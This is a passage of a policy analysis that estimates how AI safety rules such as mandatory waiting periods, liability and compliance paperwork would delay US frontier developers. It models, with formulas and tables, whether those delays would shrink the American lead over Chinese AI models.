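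Chinese officials also check for political content, so an American review might take more or less time than theirs. But the first companies through any new approval system would probably wait longest, because officials would still be working out what evidence they needed. Opponents of the MONITOR Act therefore have fairly good reason to predict delays, at least in its first year or two. But they can't assume that Chinese developers face no such delays, because Baidu's was longer than any plausible delay from SB 53.

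### A fixed wait

Most rules don't specify how long they would delay a developer, but one recent proposal does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic chief executive Amodei calls for "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems without people. A developer that had trained a much stronger model would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

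A 60-day wait wouldn't delay the next model by 60 days, because the developer's researchers would keep working with the help of older models. What they would lose is the extra speed the new model would have given them. Let *W* be the wait in days and *s* the number of times faster research goes with the new model than with the old ones. In *W* days at the old speed, the researchers do work that would have taken them *W*/*s* days with the new model, so the delay to the next model is

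*W* × (1 − 1/*s*)

The table shows the result for waits of three lengths. The speeds are illustrations.

| How much faster research goes with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 4 times | 11 days | 45 days | 68 days |

The one real number to compare these with comes from the evaluation nonprofit METR, which found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help as without it, The Straits Times reported. If so, a developer that gave up all AI help for 60 days would lose about 30 days of progress. Amodei's rule would take away only the newest model, so at present the developer would probably lose less than that. The loss would approach the full 60 to 90 days only if a new model made research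 many times faster, which is the situation the rule is meant for.

This delay also accumulates because it holds up the next model rather than the sale of the current one. If a developer produced two much stronger models a year, and each made research 1.5 times as fast, a 60-day wait for each model would set its research back about 40 days every year.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security staff can still use it during that time, according to Parekh, so some of the testing a law might require could happen then. Amodei says the company may lengthen the wait. The gap between 14 days and the 60 to 90 he wants in law suggests that even a company in favor of waiting sees a disadvantage in waiting alone.

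Anthropic also put off its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It used the time to improve security and alignment, and moved some technical staff from making models more capable to working on safety. It found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

This is useful evidence for opponents of strict rules because it gives a figure for how long serious safety work can delay a leading developer. A law that required the same level of security before training could begin would presumably have delayed Anthropic by the same six weeks, but it would not have delayed a developer that already met the standard.

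Amodei thinks developers can accept such delays without losing the race. He does call pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

### Limits on growth, and liability

A limit on how fast capabilities may grow is meant to slow developers down. If a developer could have reached some level of ability in six months and the limit made it take nine, the developer would lose three months, and good planning would not reduce that delay.

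Under Amodei's fifth principle, the government would block the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. A developer could work on safety and capability at the same time, and the delay would be however long its safety work lagged behind. If a model crossed a threshold in March and its safeguards were ready in May, the developer would lose two months. The developer would then have a strong reason to move researchers from capability to safety, which would also slow the development of its models, a delay that wouldn't appear in any official deadline.

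Liability law adds no waiting period. The developer decides how much extra checking is worthwhile, given what a lawsuit might cost. Amodei, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants companies to pay for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every safety regulation. The SAFE AI Act's rule on unintended actions could be stricter if the final text makes developers liable even when they have taken reasonable care.

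The cost of liability is hard to predict because it depends on rare events. For example, a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm has an expected cost of $10 million a year, which is more than the cost of any of the paperwork discussed below. But liability moves this expected cost to the developer from the victims, who would otherwise bear it. It adds to the country's costs only if it produces needless lawsuits or makes developers so cautious that they hold back safe models.

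### What compliance costs in money

Published estimates of the money involved are few and mostly weak. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' fiscal analysis of the bill, covers the state's own costs but gives no figure for developers. The state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mainly on eight staff. The analysis also covers the July 2025 version of the bill, which would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, a requirement that isn't in the law Newsom signed.

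*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, opposes the RAISE Act and estimates how much work it would require of a frontier developer. Rinehart asked several leading language models to read the bill and estimate the hours. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Rinehart considered the bill a heavy burden, but he described the first-year work as "effectively requiring a full-time employee". At an illustrative rate of $200 an hour, the highest first-year estimate comes to $562,000.

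That is a surprisingly small number from a critic, but it counts only hours of work, not auditors' fees or the cost of any delay. New York has since made the bill milder with amendments that cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The official methods of estimating compliance costs have problems, and asking a language model is not reliable either. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that developers of advanced models report to it every quarter. It estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that trade groups including the US Chamber of Commerce said this was far too low. It also cites a Government Accountability Office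 review of 200 federal paperwork estimates, which found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

Language models usually gave higher estimates than the official ones, so Rinehart concluded that official figures are systematically too low. But for the Commerce Department rule, ChatGPT estimated 280 hours, which is below the official figure, and Grok estimated 380, which is close to it. Claude gave the highest estimate, 1,140 hours, which is still only about half of one person's working year.

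The Future Society estimated that the European Union's draft duties on general-purpose models would cost 0.07 to 1.34 percent of the investment in a model. For GPT-4, this meant about €1 million out of €457 million, or 0.2 percent. But the estimate concerns a 2023 draft, not the duties that began to apply in August 2025. It also counts the full price of the chips as investment in one model, although a developer can use the same chips to train others. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts the cost of GPT-4's training run alone at $41 million. Treating a euro as a dollar, €1 million is about 2.5 percent of that, which is more than ten times the earlier share but still small.

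*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites much higher estimates, in which the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, or add up to 17 percent to development costs. The two estimates match only for a project with a budget of about €2.4 million. On a $1 billion training run, 17 percent would be $170 million. It is hard to see how anyone could spend that much on evaluations and documents, because most compliance costs don't rise in proportion to the cost of the training run.

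The cost is largely fixed, so it takes up a larger share of a smaller developer's budget. The table compares an illustrative compliance cost of $1 million with budgets of different sizes.

| Budget | Size | $1 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| A small startup's yearly spending (invented) | $5 million | 20 percent |
| A training run just large enough for SB 53 to apply | About $80 million | 1.3 percent |
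| Yearly revenue at which the duty to publish a safety plan begins | $500 million | 0.2 percent |
| A frontier training run, as Amodei forecast for 2024 | $1 billion | 0.1 percent |

The $80 million figure interprets an estimate in *SB 53 FAQs*, which puts the cost of a run at the law's computing threshold in the "high tens of millions of dollars", more than early-stage startups can afford. The $1 billion figure is an old forecast that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* quotes, and the trend at the time suggested that the generation after would cost $10 billion.

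The first row is why opponents talk so much about startups. The American Innovators Network's *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, a campaign against the RAISE Act, warned that smaller companies were the least able to absorb documentation and outside review. That would be a good objection if the law's main duties applied to smaller companies, but New York has now adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold for those duties. A smaller company that trains a frontier model still has to publish the report on each release, but it will already have spent tens of millions of dollars on training.

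Some of the largest cost estimates in this debate are for rules that cover ordinary businesses. *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart 2025) used language models to estimate that AB 1018, a bill about automated decisions, would cost each firm $2 million to $6 million over a decade. Rinehart argued that the bill's definitions were broad enough to cover almost any computation a business performs. Such a figure is not a good argument against a law that applies to a handful of frontier developers.

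For those developers, delays would probably cost far more than paperwork. If a new model would bring in an extra $10 million a day, a 10-day delay would put off $100 million of revenue, a hundred times the compliance budget in the table. Opponents who want to show that a safety rule is expensive should therefore focus on how long reviews would take.

BurgherGray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) raises the complaint that New York can't enforce its laws against Chinese developers, and the same complaint can be made about other states. The low cost of paperwork weakens this complaint too. If compliance adds 0.1 percent to the cost of a training run, American companies are at a disadvantage of about 0.1 percent. The complaint would be much more serious if a law required a 90-day wait.

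### The cost of differing state laws

The cost of obeying many state laws is a separate issue from the cost of obeying any one of them. *AI Regulation and Federalism* (Gundani, 2025) reports that supporters of the 2025 moratorium, including the US Chamber of Commerce and the National Small Business Association, argued that companies needed predictable standards across the country.

The cost of an additional law depends mostly on how much it differs from the others. Suppose, for illustration, that complying with one state's law costs $1 million and adjusting for each similar law costs $100,000. Ten similar laws would then cost $1.9 million, while ten unrelated ones would cost $10 million. In the worst case, two laws conflict and a company can't obey both.

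California and New York have very similar frontier safety laws, so for now, complying with both takes little more work than complying with one and probably adds no delay. New York copied California's requirements for the safety plan, including its definition of catastrophic risk. A company that meets New York's shorter deadline for incident reports will usually have met California's too. The laws may diverge, because New York's lets a state body write further rules and California's doesn't give the same power.

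Thierer's complaint about a "Sacramento Effect" is reasonable on democratic grounds, since people in other states don't vote in California. But it is in tension with the complaint about a patchwork, because the more companies follow one state's standard nationwide, the less they have to spend on complying with fifty different ones.

The claim would be much stronger if states began to require their own tests or approvals. If ten states each spent 30 days testing the same model, one after another, they would delay it by 300 days. States could avoid this by accepting each other's results, or federal law could override state requirements (preemption). Amodei wants federal law to be primarily a floor and has chosen neither solution as a general rule, which means accepting some risk of duplication.

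### Evidence from privacy and environmental law

AI safety rules are too new to have much of a record, so both sides use evidence from older laws. Opponents have a good example in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. Jia, Jin and Wagman found that venture investment in young EU technology firms fell afterward compared with investment in American ones. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel found that the law led about a third of the apps in Google's store to leave, while the number of new apps fell by half.

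These large effects show that a well-meant law can damage small companies. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whom Abiri cites, accepts that digital regulation imposes costs, especially on smaller firms, but attributes Europe's weakness in technology mainly to other causes, such as shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules and restrictive immigration policy. A law can therefore drive out thousands of small apps without being the main reason Europe has no equivalent of Google.

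The GDPR findings apply poorly to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because the GDPR covers even solo app developers. They are more relevant to rules that would reach startups, such as a broad liability law. They also give some support to the worry that regulation protects large companies from new competitors, because large companies can bear a fixed cost more easily.

Supporters of regulation prefer to cite environmental law. Abiri's point that the effects on competitiveness are small draws on a review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017). They found that countries that regulated first had some short-term losses in trade, jobs and productivity, mainly in industries that use a lot of energy or pollute heavily. These losses were small compared with the effects of other influences on where companies invest, such as transport costs and the quality of local workers.

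This is good evidence that regulated industries don't simply relocate. It is weaker evidence about delay, because the studies mostly measured trade, employment and investment. The losses also fell on the industries that the rules affected most. An AI safety law would affect frontier developers most, so an average across the economy shouldn't reassure them much. The comparison fits a disclosure law best, because its costs are tiny next to the price of chips and electricity.

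### Whether good rules speed innovation

Abiri claims that good rules often speed up innovation. This resembles the Porter hypothesis in environmental economics, which holds that strict but flexible standards lead companies to innovate, and that the gains more than cover the cost of complying. Abiri's main example is California's requirement that carmakers sell zero-emission vehicles, which he credits with the rise of Tesla.

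Dechezleprêtre and Sato don't support this stronger claim. They found that environmental rules lead companies to develop cleaner technology, but that the benefits don't seem large enough to outweigh the costs for those companies. Rules also direct innovation toward what they require. Clean-car rules led to better electric cars, and AI safety rules would probably lead to better ways to test and monitor models. Those would be valuable, but wouldn't necessarily help an American developer build a more capable model sooner.

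Abiri's examples from finance show that regulators can become faster, but they don't show that companies move faster with regulation than without it. The British financial regulator runs a "sandbox", a program in which companies test new products under supervision. The sandbox cut the time to authorization by 40 percent compared with the regulator's normal process. Companies that successfully completed their tests received 6.6 times as much investment as others, but that may only mean that the better companies completed them. Another study Abiri cites found that joining the sandbox raised funding by 15 percent. The sandbox evidently helps companies, at least in an industry where they need a license anyway.

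The evidence closest to AI is weaker. IBM reported that adopting common standards for recording where data came from cut by 58 percent the time it needed to clear outside data for use. The gain is believable, but it came from a voluntary company program. Abiri also cites a survey in which 57 percent of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main thing that would make the market for digital assets, such as cryptocurrency, grow. Investors in that market had long been unsure what was legal, whereas frontier AI has attracted enormous investment without that kind of clarity.

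Abiri concedes that bad rules slow companies down, and gives the Dodd-Frank Act as an example. Congress passed it after the 2008 financial crisis to reduce risk-taking on Wall Street. The act raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and 90 percent of small banks reported higher compliance costs. Many of these small banks stopped offering some kinds of mortgage, although Congress had been more worried about other banks.

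The most defensible version of Abiri's claim is that good design can remove much of the delay a rule causes. FDA reviews sped up when the agency had more money and deadlines to meet, and Chinese approvals sped up once companies knew which documents to submit. Congress could apply both lessons to AI by funding CAISI properly, giving it a fixed number of days to object to a model, and letting developers submit results from tests they have already run.

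## Whether a delay would shrink the American lead over China

A safety rule can slow American developers without threatening the American lead. If American models are seven months ahead and a rule delays each release by ten days, China remains well behind. But a rule that sets back the development of every new model by ten weeks could erase the lead within a few years as the delays add up. The effect also depends on how long the lead is, how much Chinese developers rely on copying American models, and what rules they face at home.

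### How far ahead American models are

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). By this measure, American companies have built every model at the frontier since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The ECI is based on item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates the ability of students from the difficulty of exam questions. CAISI, the federal testing office, uses a simple version. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

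σ(θ − δ)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores. The lag is then the time between the release of a Chinese model and the date when American models had the same ability.

CAISI (2026) applied this method to 35 models and 16 benchmarks (standard tests). In April it found that V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was about eight months behind. The gap was somewhat smaller for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

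Kimi K3, from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, narrowed the gap again in July. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) used the first test results to calculate a preliminary ECI score, which put K3 between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* NDTV reported a UK AI Security Institute study which found that leading Chinese open models matched American ones from four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. A Mozilla report in September put the lag at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

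By the end of the year the gap seemed to be widening. In November, Tom's Hardware warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that Chinese models might fall as far as nine months behind. In early December, no Chinese model was in the top ten of the testing firm Artificial Analysis's ranking, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, which was 18 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The gap had been four points in January.

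| Source | Chinese models compared | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models since 2023 | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 |
| scaling01, using the ECI | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Leading open models, 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Mozilla | Open models, September 2026 | 4 |
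| Tom's Hardware | Forecast, November 2026 | Up to 9 |

Seven months is a reasonable middle estimate of the American lead in late 2026, but four or nine would also be defensible. If a rule delays a model by a few days, that delay is much too small for any of these methods to detect.

### Why the estimates differ

Developers tend to publish the tests on which their models do well. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for K3, but scaling01 noticed that none covered cybersecurity, biology or long documents. DeepSeek's own results suggested V4 Pro matched American models released about two months earlier, not eight. CAISI chose its tests before it had any results, and some questions weren't public, so developers were less likely to have trained on them.

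News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look tiny. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). That is slightly wider than the two percent Abiri took from the previous edition. Bloomberg Intelligence reported a gap of 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the year before, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of about 3 percent.

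A percentage like this depends heavily on how hard the tests are. On one mathematics competition in CAISI's evaluation, V4 Pro scored 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. An index made up mostly of easy tests would therefore show a much smaller gap between these two models than one made up of hard tests.

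The same problem affects the Artificial Analysis ranking. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed K3 within three points of Claude Fable 5, then the leading model, and scaling01 estimated from that index that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. The firm has since adopted a new version of its test that gives 60 percent of the weight to questions that aren't public and 55 percent to complex, multi-step tasks. Chinese models do worse on this version, so part of the gap's jump from four points to 18 comes from the change of test. But Huxiu also reports that the gap grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one.

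Reports about the ranking don't always agree either. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (December 4, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. That gap would place it above MiniMax-M4, so the figure may predate the latest American releases. The article also reported that K3.1 Pro had reached the level of an American closed model within 93 days on a different index.

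The same index can yield different estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 ECI points. It also reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate it takes almost seven months to gain 8 points. A lag in points doesn't convert neatly into a lag in time, because companies release models in jumps and the frontier may have been moving faster than its long-run trend.

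Most estimates of the American lead look backward, measuring how long ago American models had the ability that Chinese models have now. For a pause, it matters more how long Chinese developers would need to reach the present American level. scaling01 estimated this for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. If trends continued, the fastest-improving Chinese companies would match it almost nine months after its release; on the overall Chinese trend, a match would take 11 months. Both figures are forecasts from short trends, but they suggest that the lead is longer than the four or five months that backward-looking estimates give.

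These figures cover only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview on February 24, six weeks before the company announced it, and Anthropic then gave it only to selected organizations. When American companies hold back their best models, the gap between publicly available models shrinks, though the actual gap may not. Chinese companies hold models back too. Alibaba has kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship closed, so comparing American models only with open Chinese ones could miss the best Chinese work.

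Benchmarks also miss some of what a country can do with its models. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. K3 still completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this doesn't show that K3 could do the same to a well-protected company. Benchmark scores also don't measure whether a government has enough chips to run many copies of a model at once.

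### What creates the lead

The main American advantage is computing power. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese labs, especially startups, have too little of it because of limited capital and American export controls on advanced chips. Chan put the Chinese lag at several months or more. Huxiu cites an estimate that one leading American developer has computing power equal to 1.8 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, over 36 times as much as DeepSeek has. A shortage of computing power slows developers in training models, running experiments and serving customers.

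DeepSeek has kept developing models despite the controls, but a shortage of chips limits how widely it can offer them. American officials say it trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips that are banned in China, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. DeepSeek says it lacks the chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers. Chinese chipmakers can't make up the shortage because American restrictions also limit their output. "Their problem is they can't get the volume," the consultant Paul Triolo said in a June report carried by Egypt Independent.

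Washington has not applied its chip export controls consistently. President Trump approved exports of Nvidia's H200, a chip two generations behind its newest design, and Beijing gave several Chinese companies conditional permission to buy it. The size of the American lead therefore depends partly on trade decisions in both Washington and Beijing that are unrelated to safety rules.

The United States also leads in funding. According to the Stanford figures in Caixin Global, American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion, and the United States had 50 notable models to China's 30. China leads in research publications. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged in May that China either trailed the United States or didn't clearly lead in each of talent, funding, regulation and computing power. China's clearest advantage is electricity. The gap in new generating capacity that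 OpenAI complained about may matter more if China gets enough chips to use the power.

American developers also use their best models for research. According to Huxiu, Claude now leads 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development, up from less than 1 percent. A better model can therefore help a developer extend its lead.

Distillation works in the other direction. A Chinese developer can send an American model many questions and train its own model to give similar answers. It can also use the American model to grade its own model's answers. Either way, the developer doesn't have to discover everything itself. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

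Chinese scholars dispute the American claim that this is theft. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted technique in the industry. That is true of distillation in general, but American companies object to developers who use it without permission to build a competing product. By May the White House had issued a memo on the practice, both houses of Congress were advancing bills against it, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were coordinating their defenses.

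Stealing a model's weights would help a rival more than distillation, because the thief would have the complete model and could run it immediately. A safety rule that requires better security could therefore protect the lead. If the security fixes Anthropic made during its six-week training delay prevent the theft of a model seven months ahead, they may preserve more of the lead than the delay lost.

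In November 2026 the American government and AI companies acted against smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and distillation. Parekh expects the American lead to grow from between three and six months to nine months. If that is right, these measures would add three to six months. A disclosure law would barely shorten the lead, and a single wait of the length Amodei proposes would shorten it by at most three months. Chip policy probably affects the lead much more than any of the milder safety rules, but waits that apply to every new model could eventually have a larger effect.

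### A simple model of the lead

The effect of a delay can be written as

New lead = old lead − *d*(1 − *f*) + *r*

Here *d* is the delay to American developers, *f* is the fraction of that delay that passes on to Chinese developers because they copy American models, and *r* is any delay that China's own rules add. All the quantities except *f* are in months.

In the earlier formula, *k*, the days of lead lost for each day of delay, equals 1 − *f*. The lead wouldn't change if Chinese developers only copied (*f* = 1), and it would shrink by the full length of the delay if they worked entirely on their own (*f* = 0).

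Suppose the lead is 7 months, the delay is 2.5 months, *f* is 0.5 and China adds no new rules. The new lead is

7 − 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) + 0 = 5.75 months

The United States would lose 1.25 months, about 18 percent of its lead. With the same *f*, a single delay would have to last 14 months to use up the whole lead.

The lead shrinks further if the delay recurs. A rule that makes each model reach customers 2.5 months late, but doesn't interrupt research, shortens the lead by 1.25 months only once. A rule that holds up work on each new model shortens it by another 1.25 months every time. The table shows how many months of the lead remain after several models are developed under a rule that holds up work.

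| Models developed under the rule | No copying (*f* = 0) | *f* = 0.5 | *f* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 5.75 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 3 | China ahead | 3.25 | 5.5 |
| 4 | China ahead | 2 | 5 |
| 6 | China ahead | China ahead | 4 |

At two models a year, the lead in the middle column would last a little under three years. Without copying, it would last less than a year and a half.

Researchers would keep working with older models during Amodei's proposed waiting period, the middle of which is about 2.5 months. If the new model would have made research 1.5 times as fast, a 2.5-month wait would delay the next model by only 25 days. With *f* at 0.5, the United States would lose about 0.4 months of its lead per model and could develop 17 models under the rule before the lead ran out. A forecast that far ahead means little, but the difference between six models and 17 shows how much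 the result depends on whether work can continue during a wait.

The formula leaves out a possible benefit of delaying only the release. If an American company keeps using a new model for its own research while outside testers examine it, the company's work doesn't slow down, and Chinese developers can't yet copy the model. With the same numbers, the lead in released models falls to 5.75 months, but the lead in models already built rises to 8.25. A long delay would still cost the company sales, which help pay for the next model. The SAFE AI Act would rule out this benefit because it requires testing before internal use.

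*f* is also constant in the formula, but in practice it probably changes. A developer that has matched the last American model has nothing left to copy, so any further progress is its own. In a very long pause, *f* would fall toward 0 as China caught up. Copying might therefore protect the lead during a delay of a few weeks but do little during a pause of a year.

### How much China depends on copying

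Nobody has measured *f* well. The documents Reuters reviewed show that Chinese organizations use the output of American models in many ways, but they don't show how much worse the Chinese models would be without it. Anthropic has repeatedly traced large-scale distillation to Chinese labs. scaling01 concludes only that some of the labs' progress comes from distillation.

According to scaling01, the fastest-growing Chinese labs had improved more quickly than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since some time between August and October 2025, despite having less computing power. Copying would explain this, but so would following labs that have already shown which approaches work, or concentrating on the abilities that popular tests reward. Looking only at the fastest labs also makes Chinese progress seem quicker than it is.

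A better test would compare how long Chinese developers take to match public American models with how long they take to match restricted ones. If copying matters a lot, matching the restricted models should take much longer. Cyber abilities offer an early, imperfect comparison, because American companies restrict them more than most other abilities. In July, UK AISI and CAISI gave models 41 software flaws to exploit. The best American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and K3 never did. This fits the idea that Chinese labs struggle without a model to copy.

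But in CAISI's tests a month earlier, GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cyber abilities than overall. It matched an American model released four months before it in cyber abilities and one released six months before it in general performance. The comparison therefore doesn't settle how much copying matters.

The November crackdown may produce better evidence. The gap on Artificial Analysis has grown recently, but too soon to show the crackdown's effect, because Chinese companies had probably trained many of the models compared there before they lost access. Their 2027 models will be more informative, although it will be hard to separate the effect of losing American outputs from the effect of losing chips.

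Blocking distillation lengthens the American lead by slowing Chinese developers, but it also makes them less dependent on American releases. That lowers *f*, so a safety delay shortens the lead by more. If the lead grew from 7 months to 9 while *f* fell from 0.5 to 0.1, a 2.5-month delay would shorten the lead by 2.25 months instead of 1.25. The United States would still be further ahead after one delay, by 6.75 months instead of 5.75, but repeated delays would use up its lead sooner.

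### The rules Chinese developers face

Chinese developers face more national AI rules than American developers do, but most of these rules govern the content that models produce for the public rather than how companies build the models. The main example is the security assessment and registration that China has required since 2023 before public release. This requirement delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot.

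China's 2023 rules exempt research and internal use, so a Chinese company can use an unregistered model to help build the next one. The assessment therefore works like an American rule that delays only the release. The seven-month lead is measured between release dates, so it already includes any time Chinese companies spend on the assessment. Only new or stricter Chinese rules would count toward *r*.

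The measured lead already reflects the time American labs spend on testing. scaling01 thinks that American labs test their models for safety much more thoroughly than Chinese labs do, which could add about another month to the true gap. If so, American companies have kept their lead despite the extra testing, and a law requiring tests they already run would reduce that lead only slightly.

China's labeling rules, in force since September 2025, require services to mark AI-generated content both visibly and in the file's metadata. Software can add the marks automatically. The rules help readers recognize AI-generated content but don't slow model training.

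In October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, which AsiaOne published that month, the draft would restrict the deployment of certain models overseas but not foreigners' access to them through websites and apps. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases. The controls might make it harder for Chinese companies to win customers abroad, but Chinese researchers could develop models as before.

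The kind of safety work that American bills would require is newer in China and largely voluntary. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, of which only 3.6 percent came with a safety report from the developer.

Chinese AI companies have begun to do more safety work. Tencent published an 81-page document about its Hy4 model that includes evaluations by outsiders. DeepSeek hired a third party to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights in stages. Some of this work may take time that the companies would otherwise have spent on new abilities, but none of them has said how much.

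The Chinese government is also paying more attention to severe risks. In September it published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, a policy document that now includes the loss of human control over AI. Officials have announced plans for legislation covering AI from development to use. If the law required tests before training or internal use, *r* could become significant. For now it is safest to set *r* at zero, because the planned law isn't yet delaying any developers.

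Thorbecke thinks this activity weakens the claim that America can't slow down because of China. It does weaken the claim that Chinese companies ignore safety. But a company can publish a long safety document without slowing down, just as an American company can comply with SB 53 with almost no delay. Showing that China is matching a stricter American rule would require evidence that Chinese companies have delayed models.

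### Whether China would match an American restraint

An agreement with China could protect the lead even if both countries slowed down a lot. If each delayed its next model by three months, the lead would stay the same, which is the case in the formula where *f* is 0 and *r* equals *d*. If Chinese developers also copied American models, they would lose some more time.

The talks of late 2026 did not produce such an agreement. Bessent's September proposal concerned warnings about AI incidents, and the dialogue that followed covers testing practices, so neither would make a Chinese developer wait.

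Trump and Xi discussed AI at the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November. China said in its account of the meeting that the countries should coordinate to prevent security risks and keep AI "always under human control". Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, according to Thorbecke. Bessent added that the leaders didn't want AI to be autonomous in major military actions. A limit on military use could be valuable, but it wouldn't affect how quickly either country develops more capable models.

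The American proposals for slowing down may make an agreement harder to reach. Amodei combined his September call with a request for stricter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. In the formula, this combination makes sense for the United States, because restrictions that added three months to the lead would offset more than two rounds of a delay that takes away 1.25 months each time. But *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who saw the call as an attempt to contain China. One of them, the telecom analyst Ma Jihua, said that companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running".

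Qi chose experts who agreed with one another, and a state newspaper isn't a reliable guide to what Chinese negotiators would accept. Still, China has little reason to match American restraint if it expects the United States to keep cutting off its supply of chips. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries didn't slow down too.

An agreement would also need a way to check that both sides were complying. Officials can see when a company releases a model, so a promise to test before release would be fairly easy to monitor. A promise not to use a finished model for internal research would be much harder to monitor, but it is the one that matters for the delays that accumulate.

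### The rules that could cost the lead

The China argument is strongest against a long pause that binds only American developers when the American lead is short. Suppose the lead is four months, the pause lasts six, and Chinese developers rely on copying for a fifth of their progress. The United States would lose 4.8 months and end up slightly behind. Shorter delays repeated for every model could eventually have the same result. Supporters of these policies can answer that China might agree to slow down too, or that the pause would prevent something worse than losing the lead, but they can't assume that the United States would keep its lead.

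Congress could reduce the risk by making any waiting period depend on the size of the American lead. CAISI already measures how far Chinese models lag, so a law could shorten or suspend the waiting period when the lag fell below a set number of months. The measurements would have to improve, because the choice of tests can change the result by several months. Such a law would also give developers a reason to prefer whichever test showed China close behind.

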